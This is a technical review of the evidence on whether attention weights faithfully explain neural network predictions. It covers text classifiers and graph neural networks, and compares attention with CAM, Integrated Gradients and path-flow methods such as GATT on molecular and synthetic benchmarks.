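The output of a linear classifier is a weighted average of the hidden vectors' class scores, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If the hidden vectors are nearly alike, so are their class scores, and changing the attention weights can't change the output much. For example, with the earlier classifier w = (1, −1), the hidden vectors (2, 1), (2, 1.1) and (2.1, 1) have class scores of 1, 0.9 and 1.1, so any attention weights give an output between 0.9 and 1.1. In the original three-node example, the output could be anywhere from −1 to 2.

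Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTM encoders produce similar hidden vectors within a text. They measured conicity, the average cosine between each of a text's hidden vectors and their mean. Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

To test whether this similarity was the cause, they trained new networks with a penalty on conicity. On Yelp reviews, conicity fell from 0.53 to 0.06, while accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 95.4%. Shuffling the weights now changed the predictions considerably, and in several datasets far fewer of the largest weights had to be erased to change the predicted class. Punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the text in Yelp reviews, and their share of attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. The earlier share may have been so high because the hidden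 vector at a punctuation mark had come to summarise the words around it.

The similarity of the vectors is only part of the explanation. In question answering, conicity was also well above the random level, yet erasing the ordinary LSTM's largest attention weights quickly changed its answers, because attention often fell on the answer itself. Conicity also ignores vector length, and a classifier may depend on small differences between the vectors.

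Serrano and Smith tested the effect of the encoders by removing them. The table shows how often erasing one sentence changed the predicted class in the Hierarchical Attention Network with its usual recurrent encoders and with no encoders.

| Dataset | Largest weight, with encoders | Random, with encoders | Largest weight, without | Random, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 1.8 | 20.7 | 6.2 |
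| IMDB | 14.4 | 3.6 | 41.4 | 9.9 |
| Amazon | 10.3 | 5.4 | 39.6 | 19.8 |
| Yelp | 10.4 | 3.4 | 26.4 | 13.6 |

Erasing the largest weight changed the class two to four times as often in models without encoders. But random erasures also had more effect, so these models' predictions were more fragile in general. Erasing weights in sequence gives better evidence. In these models, ranking by attention was generally as good as ranking by gradient or better, although ranking by the product of the two still often did best.

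### Task-scaling

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tried to reduce the effect of this mixing. Their method, task-scaling, gives each word a factor tᵢ that does not depend on its context. The weighted sum becomes

Σᵢ αᵢtᵢhᵢ

In the simplest version, the network learns one number for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies the word's initial vector by this number and adds up the coordinates of the result to get tᵢ. Classification performance stayed about the same.

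The team deleted words from the text itself, in order of importance, until the predicted class changed. The table shows the average fraction of words they had to delete, before and after adding task-scaling.

| Encoder | Ranked by weight | Ranked by gradient | Ranked by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.44 → 0.20 |
| BERT | 0.59 → 0.46 | 0.52 → 0.34 | 0.52 → 0.29 |
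| Neighbouring words only | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| Each word separately | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.15 |

Task-scaling helped most when the ranking included the gradient. Rankings based on attention weights alone improved only slightly with the LSTM and BERT, and not at all with the other two encoders. With tanh attention, deleting just the word with the largest weight changed the prediction in 7.3% of texts with task-scaling and 8.4% without it.

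This is probably because the sum now depends on αᵢtᵢ, while a heat map of the attention weights shows only αᵢ. The other two rankings account for tᵢ because they use the gradient with respect to αᵢ, which includes it. Adding task-scaling therefore helps little if the user still reads the plain weights.

Better rankings may also not explain all of the improvement. These figures compare different trained networks, and a network whose predictions are easier to change will need fewer deletions under any ranking. Consistent with this, task-scaling also reduced the number of deletions for most explanations that don't use attention. Testing a random ranking on each network would help separate the two effects.

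### The missing test on graph readouts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have erased, shuffled or replaced the node weights of a graph readout in this way. Magister and Liò still cite the 2019 text experiments to explain why attention in graph networks needs careful interpretation. In the nearest recent tests, Jiang and colleagues overrode the weights of whole meta-paths, and Chraki and colleagues removed heavily weighted images from collections. *GCE-MIL* (2026), which concerns patches of microscope images, points out that training optimises attention weights for accurate predictions, not for their quality as evidence. This reason for doubt applies equally to graphs.

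The experiments would be easy to run on some existing graph networks. In the readout that Zeng and colleagues use, for example, a researcher could keep the hidden vectors fixed, substitute other weights and run the final predictor again. That network predicts a number rather than a class, so the researcher would have to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

Equal weights would be an important baseline here too. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), a review, cites a comparison of 17 pooling methods on 28 datasets in which no method was consistently best and networks without the extra pooling matched most of them. Most of that evidence concerns methods that shrink the graph between layers, not attention in the readout. But if a model with equal weights predicts as well as one with learned weights on a graph dataset, that dataset is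 poorly suited to testing whether attention explains predictions.

Graph layers, like recurrent encoders, can make hidden vectors more alike. Suppose each layer averages each atom's vector in ethanol with those of its neighbours, and the classifier is again w = (1, −1). With the original atom features, the class scores range from −1 to 1, so changing the attention weights can move the output by up to 2. This maximum change falls to 1 after one layer and 0.5 after two. Unless training offset this by making the numbers in w larger, each layer would make the prediction less sensitive to the attention weights.

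## Attention compared with other attribution methods on molecules

A program can sometimes determine which parts of a molecule should matter for a prediction, whereas people usually have to judge this for images and text. For example, chemistry software can find a benzene ring in a molecule and list its six carbon atoms. A researcher can train a network to predict whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, then check whether an attribution method assigns importance to those atoms.

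*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used questions of this kind to compare attention with other attribution methods, and attention did poorly. However, the paper tested edge attention inside the graph layers, not the node weights of a readout.

### Tasks with computable answers

Four of the tasks are to predict whether a molecule contains particular groups of atoms: a benzene ring; fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen); an unbranched carbon chain and a carbonyl group; or an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. The correct explanation consists of the atoms in those groups. If a molecule has two benzene rings, highlighting either ring or both counts as correct.

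The datasets contain equal numbers of molecules for every combination of groups. For fluoride and carbonyl, 1,200 molecules have both groups, 1,200 have only fluoride, 1,200 have only carbonyl, and 1,200 have neither. A network that detected only fluoride would therefore classify just three quarters of them correctly.

Another task is to predict logP, which describes how a substance divides between water and octanol, an oily liquid. The Crippen model estimates logP by giving each type of atom a fixed value and adding up the values of all the atoms in the molecule. The network learns to predict this total, and a correct attribution gives each atom its Crippen value. In three further tasks, the network labels nodes in artificial graphs.

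### Four architectures and four criteria

The team used four kinds of network. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), messages depend only on the node vectors. The message passing network (MPNN) also uses the edges, and Graph Nets adds a vector for the whole graph. Only the fourth, the Graph Attention Network (GAT), has attention weights to test. NeurIPS published the paper in 2020, after a reviewer criticised the submitted version for leaving out GATs.

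For each combination of architecture, attribution method and task, the team scanned 195 model configurations and kept the best 10%, or about 20, all of which scored above 95% on the prediction task. This selection matters because an attribution method is unlikely to identify the benzene ring in a molecule if the network never learned to detect it.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues judged the methods by four criteria:

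- Accuracy is how well the attributions match the correct answer. For the tasks about groups of atoms, the measure is the same AUC that Knyazev and colleagues used. For logP, it is Kendall's τ.
- Consistency is how little the accuracy varies among the best configurations.
- Faithfulness is how closely attribution accuracy follows the network's own performance when the team deliberately damages the training data.
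- Stability is how little attribution accuracy changes when a small alteration to the molecule leaves both the prediction and the correct atoms the same. The team tested 1,600 altered molecules.

This definition of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. It tests whether attributions get worse as the network gets worse, which would suggest that they depend on what the network learned, but it doesn't compare them directly with the network's computation.

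### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) comes from image classification, and Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already adapted it to graphs. It works when a network pools its hidden vectors and then applies a linear classifier. With a sum as the readout, the output is

w · Σᵢ hᵢ = Σᵢ w · hᵢ

CAM gives node i the score w · hᵢ, which is the class score from the earlier analysis of attention pooling. Mean pooling divides every score by the number of nodes, so the nodes' ranking stays the same.

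Class activation mapping (CAM) scores node i by w · hᵢ, its class score. With attention pooling, the output is Σᵢ αᵢ(w · hᵢ), so the corresponding score is αᵢ(w · hᵢ), the node's contribution to the output. A CAM-style explanation of an attention readout therefore has to multiply each attention weight by the node's class score, which the attention weight alone leaves out.

CAM has an advantage on the logP task. The Crippen formula sums one value per atom, and so does a linear classifier after a summed readout. A network can therefore match the formula by giving each atom a class score equal to its Crippen value, and CAM then returns the correct attributions.

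### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients works with any network whose output has gradients. It starts from a baseline input x′ that carries no information and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Along the way it averages the gradient of the output f, and then multiplies by the total change in the input:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

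Averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline helps when several parts of the input support the same prediction. Suppose a detector adds up the oxygen signals in ethylene glycol but caps its output at 1. Each of the two oxygens has a signal of 1, so the sum is 2 and a small change to either signal does not affect the output. The gradient at the actual input is therefore zero, and multiplying it by the input gives both atoms an attribution of zero. Along the path, the gradient for each oxygen is 1 until the sum reaches the cap halfway, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so each atom gets an attribution of 0.5.

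The baseline for each molecule was a graph with the same bonds but with every atom and bond type marked "unspecified". A network might respond unpredictably to such a graph, so the team added some of these graphs, with random labels, to the training data.

The earlier three-node example shows how the methods differ. Here Integrated Gradients starts from hidden vectors of zero, for which the output is 0.

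| Node | Attention weight | Class score | Contribution | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | 2 | 0.730 | 1.167 |
| 2 | 0.114 | −1 | −0.114 | −0.263 |
| 3 | 0.521 | 0 | 0 | −0.288 |

The last two columns each add up to the output, 0.616. Integrated Gradients gives node 3 a negative score because, as the node's vector grows along the path, it takes attention weight away from node 1. The contribution treats the attention weights as fixed, while Integrated Gradients also counts the effect of changing them.

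### Turning edge attention into atom scores

A GAT assigns weights to messages between atoms, but the correct answers are lists of atoms. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues converted one into the other in two steps:

1. Average each edge's attention weight over the network's layers and attention heads. (Their experiments used a single head.)
2. Give half of each edge's average to each of the two atoms it connects.

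A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that splitting each edge's score equally between its two atoms would reflect each atom's contribution. The doubt is reasonable because the attention weights of the messages entering an atom always add up to 1, so every atom gets ½ from them, whatever the network has learned. Atoms' scores can differ only in the part that comes from the messages they send.

Atoms with more neighbours send more messages, which tends to raise their scores. In ethanol, for example, the middle carbon scores 1.17 and the end carbon and the oxygen each score 0.92, even when every atom divides its attention equally among itself and its neighbours. This could make attention perform worse on the fluoride and carbonyl task, because a fluorine atom and a carbonyl oxygen each have only one neighbour.

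Averaging over layers adds another problem, because the weights in later layers apply to vectors that already mix information from several atoms. Attention pooling also weights such vectors, but it assigns one weight directly to each node, so there are no edge scores to divide between atoms. The study's result therefore applies to averaged edge attention and doesn't show how readout weights would have scored.

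### The ranking

CAM and Integrated Gradients had the highest accuracy across tasks and architectures, with statistically significant differences in 90% of the pairwise comparisons. They also varied least between configurations, although fewer of those comparisons were significant. With shuffled training labels, CAM's accuracy followed the network's performance most closely. On altered molecules, no method changed much on average, but CAM's accuracy fluctuated least.

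Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend CAM with a GCN if good attributions are essential. CAM requires a network that ends in a global pooling step, so for other networks they recommend Integrated Gradients. Their third choice is Grad-CAM, a variant of CAM that uses gradients.

They conclude that attention "performed poorly" as an attribution method, but add that they tried only one way of turning attention into attributions and that another might do better. Most of the other methods also did worse on GATs than on other networks, so part of attention's low score may come from the architecture. The fairest comparison is between attention and other methods on the same GAT. In the tests with shuffled labels, CAM was the most faithful method on GATs too.

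Networks that predicted well did not always give accurate attributions. Attribution accuracy fell late in training even when the network was not overfitting, so choosing when to stop training by prediction accuracy alone could produce a network that is harder to explain.

### Toxicity and other molecular properties

Detecting a benzene ring is much simpler than predicting toxicity, which can have dozens of structural causes. Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, therefore built tests at three levels of difficulty:

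| Level | Datasets | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern | Benzene rings, three-membered rings | The ring |
| Many patterns | Mutagenicity, liver damage | Any of 46 or 12 known warning structures |
| Property cliffs | Inhibition of hERG and of CYP450 | The part that differs between two similar molecules |

A property cliff is a pair of molecules with similar structures but very different properties. For hERG, a target that drugs must avoid, a pair counted as a cliff only if the two molecules differed in potency by a factor of more than 100.

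The team tested attention on GATs, again dividing edge scores equally between atoms, along with CAM, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients generally did best. On the ring tasks, the methods consistently beat random attributions, but most failed on property cliffs, with F1 scores between 0.10 and 0.29.

The networks' poor predictions were part of the problem. On CYP450, their AUC for predicting the property was only 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. GAT predicted worst on both cliff datasets and on liver damage, so its attention weights contained less useful information.

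Property cliffs also cause problems for attention because its weights are normalised. *MolLedger* (2026) compares attribution methods on pairs of molecules that differ in one place. It points out that the atoms shared by both molecules may receive different attention weights simply because the changed part takes more or less of the total, as happened to the oxygen in ethanol and propanol.

### AttentiveFP and sugar chains

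AttentiveFP weights atoms with a query computed from the molecule, so its weights are closer to attention pooling than GAT's. In *GLAMOUR*, Mohapatra, An and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021) used AttentiveFP on glycans, chains of sugars that often branch. Each node was a whole sugar unit, and the network predicted whether a glycan would trigger an immune response.

The team trained five architectures and looked for the combination of architecture and attribution method that gave the most consistent results across 25 trained copies. They chose AttentiveFP with Integrated Gradients. Although AttentiveFP has built-in attention weights, they took their explanation from a separate attribution method.

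But Mohapatra and colleagues tested only consistency, and a method can make the same error all 25 times. In every copy, for instance, splitting edge scores equally would favour nodes with many neighbours. They also found that the highest-ranked sugars, including xylose and fucose, agreed with experimental findings. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the network relied on those sugars.

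### When the network uses another route

All tests with known answers depend on the assumption that a network that predicts correctly also uses the intended atoms. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) disputes this assumption.

Suppose a network detects benzene from three neighbouring carbons in the ring, because this is enough to classify nearly every molecule in the data. A faithful explanation would highlight those three atoms and give all others a score of zero. In a molecule with six ring atoms and six others, that explanation would have an AUC of 75%, because the other three ring atoms tie with the atoms outside the ring. An unfaithful method that always highlighted the whole ring would score 100%.

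Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues included several controls relevant to this objection. Balancing the data rules out some shortcuts, such as detecting fluoride alone, and requiring high accuracy rules out networks that failed the task. But neither control rules out a network that recognises a group from only some of its atoms. For logP, they acknowledge that the networks might have learned a method other than the Crippen formula, but consider this unlikely given the networks' accuracy.

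The team also checked untrained networks, whose attributions were no better than random on average, so the methods do not find the right atoms from the molecule's structure alone. Shuffling the labels extends the check to networks that have learned only part of the task.

The most direct control deliberately gave the networks a second feature they could use to predict the labels. The labels depended only on whether a molecule contained group P. Half of the training molecules had neither P nor a second group, Q. The rest all had P, and the team increased the share that also had Q. As that share grew, the networks got worse at recognising molecules with P alone and better at recognising those with both groups. The attributions of CAM and Integrated Gradients also came to match the two groups together more closely.

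This is good evidence that the two methods respond to what a network has learned. But the control again assumes what the correct explanation is, in this case that the network uses both groups. When P and Q always occur together in training, a network could rely on Q alone, and a faithful explanation would then leave out P.

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (2023) shows how far a method's agreement with the assumed answer can diverge from its faithfulness. The table gives the scores of four methods on two molecular tasks, where higher accuracy and lower unfaithfulness are better.

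| Method | Benzene, accuracy | Benzene, unfaithfulness | Fluoride and carbonyl, accuracy | Fluoride and carbonyl, unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.108 | 0.513 | 0.087 | 0.440 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.174 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.291 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.513 | 0.008 | 0.466 |

Integrated Gradients was the most faithful method on benzene, but it ranked last in accuracy, matching the ring less well than random highlighting did. SubgraphX, which searches for an important part of the graph, matched the ring best but was no more faithful than random highlighting. The networks may have been using something other than the full ring.

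The liver data raise a similar doubt. Rao and colleagues report attribution accuracies of 0.835 to 0.938 on this dataset, but their networks classified only 38% to 43% of molecules correctly. Always predicting the largest of the three classes would be correct for 39% of the dataset. If a network has learned so little about liver damage, a close match between its attributions and the known warning structures is weak evidence that it uses those structures.

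### Networks with weights set by hand

One way to meet the objection is to build the network instead of training it. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern by a known rule. The networks made no errors in tests on millions of molecules, so if an attribution method highlights the wrong atoms, the method is at fault.

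Integrated Gradients did best of the seven methods tested, but its results depended heavily on the readout. With one readout, it ranked every pattern atom above every atom outside the pattern in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns. With another, which takes the maximum over the nodes, it did so for only one pattern, even though both readouts detect the same patterns from the same hidden vectors.

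Integrated Gradients sometimes failed even with the better readout. In one molecule, it scored a carbon outside the pattern higher than the NH₂ group inside it, although the carbon had no effect on the prediction. The carbon had raised the network's internal values at intermediate points on the path from the baseline, and Integrated Gradients counted those temporary effects.

The team then built a second network for one of the patterns. It makes the same predictions as the first but performs redundant calculations with neighbouring atoms, and Integrated Gradients spread its scores onto those neighbours. A method that does well in the 2020 comparison can therefore mislead on a particular network. Matuszek and colleagues caution that their networks show such failures are possible, but don't show how common they are in trained networks.

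### Readout weights in newer benchmarks

None of the seven methods in that test uses attention weights, and other recent benchmarks also leave them out. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) used 50,000 molecules and seven tasks, from finding a boron atom to counting rings. They trained GATs but explained them with methods other than attention. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists eight methods for explaining node classification, none of which uses attention.

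Proszewska and colleagues added a test that would suit readout weights. If a molecule contains no boron, no atom should stand out in an explanation of why the network found none. They counted an explanation as correct if no atom's score was an outlier within the molecule. For their most accurate type of network, Integrated Gradients passed in only 39% of cases on average, and gradient-based methods tended to highlight parts of a molecule even when the molecule lacked the pattern. Attention pooling could pass by giving every atom a similar weight, but the softmax does not ensure this.

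Researchers who train attention networks on molecules now often use other attribution methods alongside attention weights. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) adds Integrated Gradients because attention weights do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* (2026), however, rules out Integrated Gradients for the networks it studies, which merge atoms into larger units, because that method needs inputs and outputs to correspond one to one.

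*BiScale-GTR* (2026) contains the closest recent test on molecules. It scores fragments of a molecule by combining attention weights across the layers of a transformer, then removes the highest-scoring fragments and measures how much the prediction changes. The attention weights control how fragments exchange information, so they too differ from readout weights.

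## Tracing attention through several graph layers

A readout weight applies to a hidden vector, and after a few graph layers that vector combines features from many nodes. To find out which nodes contributed to a prediction, a researcher also has to trace the weights back through those layers.

### A large weight on the wrong atom

In this example, a network is meant to detect oxygen in ethanol, a chain of three atoms: end carbon, middle carbon and oxygen. Each atom starts with one feature, 1 for oxygen and 0 for carbon. One layer with edge attention replaces each atom's number with a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours', and attention pooling combines the results. To keep the arithmetic short, the layer has no trained matrix or nonlinear function.

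| Receiving atom | Weight on end carbon | Weight on middle carbon | Weight on oxygen | New number | Readout weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.1 |
| Middle carbon | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Oxygen | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The output is 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.62. A heat map of the readout weights would colour the middle carbon most strongly, although its own feature is 0. All of the 0.62 comes from the oxygen, and 0.56 of it passes through the middle carbon.

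Multiplying each weight by the node's class score does not solve this problem. The middle carbon's contribution is still by far the largest, at 0.56, because its hidden vector now includes the oxygen's feature.

### Following paths back to the input

In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues developed GATT, which traces edge attention through several layers. GATT explains the prediction for one target node by giving each edge of the graph a score. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024).

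The method starts from the computation tree, which lists everything that goes into the target's final vector. The target is the root, and its children are the nodes whose vectors it averages in the last layer, including itself. Their children are the nodes they average in the layer before, and so on down to the input features. The same atom can appear at several places in the tree.

Suppose the ethanol network has two graph layers and the target is the end carbon. The first layer has the weights in the table above. In the second layer, the end carbon gives itself a weight of 0.4 and the middle carbon 0.6. The tree has five paths from an input to the root. The flow along a path is the product of its two weights.

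| Path from input to target | First layer × second layer | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| End carbon → end carbon → end carbon | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Middle carbon → end carbon → end carbon | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| End carbon → middle carbon → end carbon | 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Middle carbon → middle carbon → end carbon | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Oxygen → middle carbon → end carbon | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

The flows add up to 1 because the weights entering each atom add up to 1. An edge's score is the sum of the flows of the paths that use it. Four of the five paths use the edge from the middle carbon to the end carbon, so its score is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.80. A path that uses the same edge in more than one layer adds its flow once for each use, as the first path does with the end carbon's link to itself.

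A quicker way to get the same number is to multiply the edge's weight, at each place the edge appears in the tree, by the weights between it and the root, and then add the results. The edge from the middle carbon appears next to the root with a weight of 0.6 and again one level down, where the product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the total is 0.80.

In matrix form, let Aₘ be the table of attention weights in layer m, with one row per receiving node. For a network of L layers and a target v, the score of the edge from j to k is

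Φᵥ(j → k) = Σₘ [A_L ⋯ Aₘ₊₁]ᵥₖ [Aₘ]ₖⱼ

The first factor is the total flow to the target from node k after layer m. When m is the last layer, this factor is 1 if k is the target and 0 otherwise. Using the matrix product avoids listing every path. If every node has ten neighbours and also receives its own vector, three layers produce 11³, or 1,331, paths to each target.

### What the average over layers leaves out

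The usual way to score an edge is to average its attention weight over the layers, as Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues did before dividing the result between atoms. The next table compares the two calculations for ethanol. Three of the second-layer weights apply to messages into the middle carbon and the oxygen. These weights don't affect the end carbon, because no later layer passes those messages on.

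| Edge | First layer | Second layer | Average | GATT score for the end carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle carbon → end carbon | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Oxygen → middle carbon | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| End carbon → middle carbon | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Middle carbon → oxygen | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0 |

Averaging gives the highest score to the edge from the middle carbon to the oxygen. That edge cannot affect the end carbon in a two-layer network, because its message would take one step to reach the oxygen and two more to reach the end carbon. Averaging also treats an edge's weights in the two layers alike and ignores how many paths use the edge.

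The average also stays the same whichever node the network is labelling. GATT produces separate scores for each target node, so it can at least give different explanations for different predictions.

### Masking an edge and measuring the change

To test the scores, Shin and colleagues removed one edge's attention at a time and measured how much the target's prediction changed. If the scores are faithful, removing attention from higher-scoring edges should change the prediction more. They masked each edge before the softmax so that the remaining weights into that node still summed to 1. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights in text classifiers to keep the same sum.

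The ethanol network shows how such a test works. Its output for the end carbon is 0.42, which is the flow from the oxygen. Masking either the oxygen's edge to the middle carbon or the middle carbon's edge to the end carbon in both layers lowers the output to 0. Masking the edge from the end carbon to the middle carbon raises the output to about 0.47, because part of the freed weight goes to the oxygen. Masking the remaining edge changes nothing. Over these four edges, the size of the change correlates at 0.91 with the GATT scores and at 0.32 with the averages.

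Shin and colleagues found that GATT scores correlated strongly with the measured changes in trained GATs, but far more weakly in GATv2, Brody and Alon's revised version. GATT's success therefore depends on the kind of attention as well as on how it combines the weights.

The team also tested GATT on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known. In Infection, some nodes of a random graph are infected, and the network must predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation is the shortest path between the two. In BA-Shapes, house-shaped groups of five nodes are attached to a larger random graph, and the network must identify a node's place in its house. The correct explanation is the set of edges in that house. GATT identified the correct edges much better than plain averaging did. The comparison also included explanation methods that do not use attention,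 but Shin and colleagues emphasize the gain over averaging.

Infection comes from *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, which objected to tests in which a network may use something other than the intended pattern. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists the faults that Infection's designers wanted to avoid. A network may treat one class as the default, without detecting that class's pattern. It may have learned the task badly, or a trivial explanation, such as the target's nearest neighbours, may score well without any connection to how the network makes its prediction.

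The last fault matters for GATT because its scores fall with distance from the target, as each extra step multiplies the flow by another number below 1. Some of GATT's advantage could therefore come from the shape of the graph rather than from what the network learned. With equal weights in every layer, the four edges in the table would score 0.75, 0.17, 0.17 and 0 for the end carbon. The first and last scores hardly depend on training. The learned weights matter for the middle two, favouring the oxygen over the end carbon by seven to one. Running GATT with equal weights on each benchmark would separate the effect of the graph's shape from that of the learned weights.

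### The same ranking for every target

Shin and colleagues attribute the weaker results on GATv2 to a property of the original GAT that Brody and Alon call static attention, in which the receiving node does not affect how its neighbours rank. Formally, attention is static if, for any setting of the trained parameters, one item scores at least as high as all the others for every query. Here the queries are the receiving nodes, and the items are the nodes they could attend to.

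Brody and Alon proved that each attention head in a GAT layer ranks nodes in a fixed order, whatever the target node. If two atoms are both neighbours of the same ten atoms, a head must give more weight to the same one of the two for all ten, unless the scores tie. A GAT with several heads can combine their rankings but cannot choose a new one for each target.

A small artificial task demonstrates the cost. One group of nodes holds letters with numbers attached, such as A with 3 and B with 1. Another group holds only letters, and each of its nodes must find its own letter in the first group and return the number. Every node in the second group has an edge to every node in the first, so each must prefer a different neighbour. A GAT with one head could not even fit the training data. With eight heads it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 solved the task perfectly with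 one head, even with 100 letters. It computes the raw score as

aᵢⱼ = u · LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ ‖ hⱼ])

where the nonlinear function comes before the product with u, so the terms for the two nodes no longer separate.

With static attention, a large weight from j to i may reflect the layer's tendency to weight j heavily in general, so it does not show that j is especially relevant to i. A GATT score has the same limitation because it is a product of such weights.

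*Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) reports a consensus that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions, and cites static attention and Jain and Wallace's text experiments as reasons researchers dispute attention as an explanation. Unlike the text experiments, static attention concerns a limit on what a GAT can compute. A GAT that ranks all neighbours alike still uses those weights, and a description of them can still be accurate. Shin and colleagues' results even weigh against linking this limit to unreliable explanations, since attention flows tracked the effects of masking better in the less flexible network.

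### The content of the messages

GATT multiplies only attention weights, whereas a GAT layer also transforms every message with a trained matrix and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The flows therefore measure how much weight a path had, but not the content of the messages passed along it.

In a network without nonlinear functions, each path contributes its flow multiplied by the class score of its starting node's features after the trained matrices have transformed them. If carbon's class score is 1 and oxygen's is −1, the end carbon's output in the two-layer example is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. The path from the oxygen has the largest flow of the five, but it counts against the class. GATT scores cannot show this because they are never negative.

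Nonlinear functions cause a further loss. If a ReLU after the first layer sets the middle carbon's vector to zero, the oxygen's path still has a flow of 0.42, but nothing from the oxygen reaches the end carbon along it.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes GOAt, a method that writes the output of a ReLU network as a sum of many products. Each product includes the input feature at the start of a path, the entries of the trained matrices along it, the strengths of its edges and a record of which ReLU functions were active. In an attention network, the flow corresponds only to the edge strengths, so it is not a full account of the path.

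Other methods also assign relevance to whole paths. GNN-LRP, for example, passes the output's relevance backwards through the layers and gives a value to each walk between nodes. The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers, but in *Efficient Computation of Higher-Order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed how to add up the values for part of the graph without an exponential amount of computation. GATT's main advantage over these methods is therefore its simplicity, since it needs only the attention weights the network has already computed.

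The weights can also change when irrelevant parts of the graph change. *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* reports that the interpretations of attention-based graph networks are unstable when someone adds edges or nodes. Flows are more sensitive to this than single weights because they multiply the weights along a path. If new neighbours take half of the attention at both steps of a two-step path, each weight halves but the flow falls to a quarter of its original value.

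### Paths between distant nodes

Graph transformers let every node attend to every other, so distant nodes can connect in a single step. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) traces attention in these networks by averaging the weights over the heads in each layer and multiplying the resulting matrices. For two layers, the product A₂A₁ gives the total flow from each node to every other. GATT uses the same products but assigns the flow to edges.

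The team trained networks with one or two layers to label nodes in seven graphs of papers, web pages and Wikipedia articles. When attention had no bias towards nearby nodes, the strongest flows had almost no overlap with the original edges, with an F1 score below 4% in every case. A few "reference nodes" received high attention from all the others. In networks with a bias towards nearby nodes, each node mostly attended to itself and its neighbours, yet on some graphs these networks were about as accurate as those without the bias.

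El and colleagues suggest that the networks without the bias classify a node by comparing it with the reference nodes. The flows are consistent with this idea but do not establish it, and deleting the reference nodes would test it directly. They warn that multiplying the attention matrices may miss nonlinear interactions between layers. The calculation also omits the node's old vector, which each layer of these networks adds to the attention output. A node may therefore keep far more of its own features than the product A₂A₁ suggests.

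### Deleting image regions

A deletion test gives more favourable evidence for attention in graph networks, although it does not trace paths. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans, 2026) divided each photograph into seven regions and used a GAT to relate them. The network predicted which of 24 types of composition a photograph had, such as a single centred shape or a strong perspective.

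The team scored each region by adding up the attention weights on the messages it sent, averaged over the heads. They then removed regions one at a time by setting their vectors to zero before the GAT, and measured how far the network's confidence in its original predictions fell. They compared removing regions with the highest attention first, with the lowest attention first, and in random order.

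The network's confidence fell fastest when the regions with the most attention were removed first. Removing the region with the most attention lowered the predicted probability by 0.180 on average, compared with 0.037 for a random region. Over the whole sequence of removals, the area between the curves for highest-first and random order was 0.1449, and the area between random and lowest-first was 0.1040. Keeping only the three regions with the most attention gave an F1 score of 73.8%, not far below the full network's 80.4%, while keeping only the three with the least gave 36.9%.

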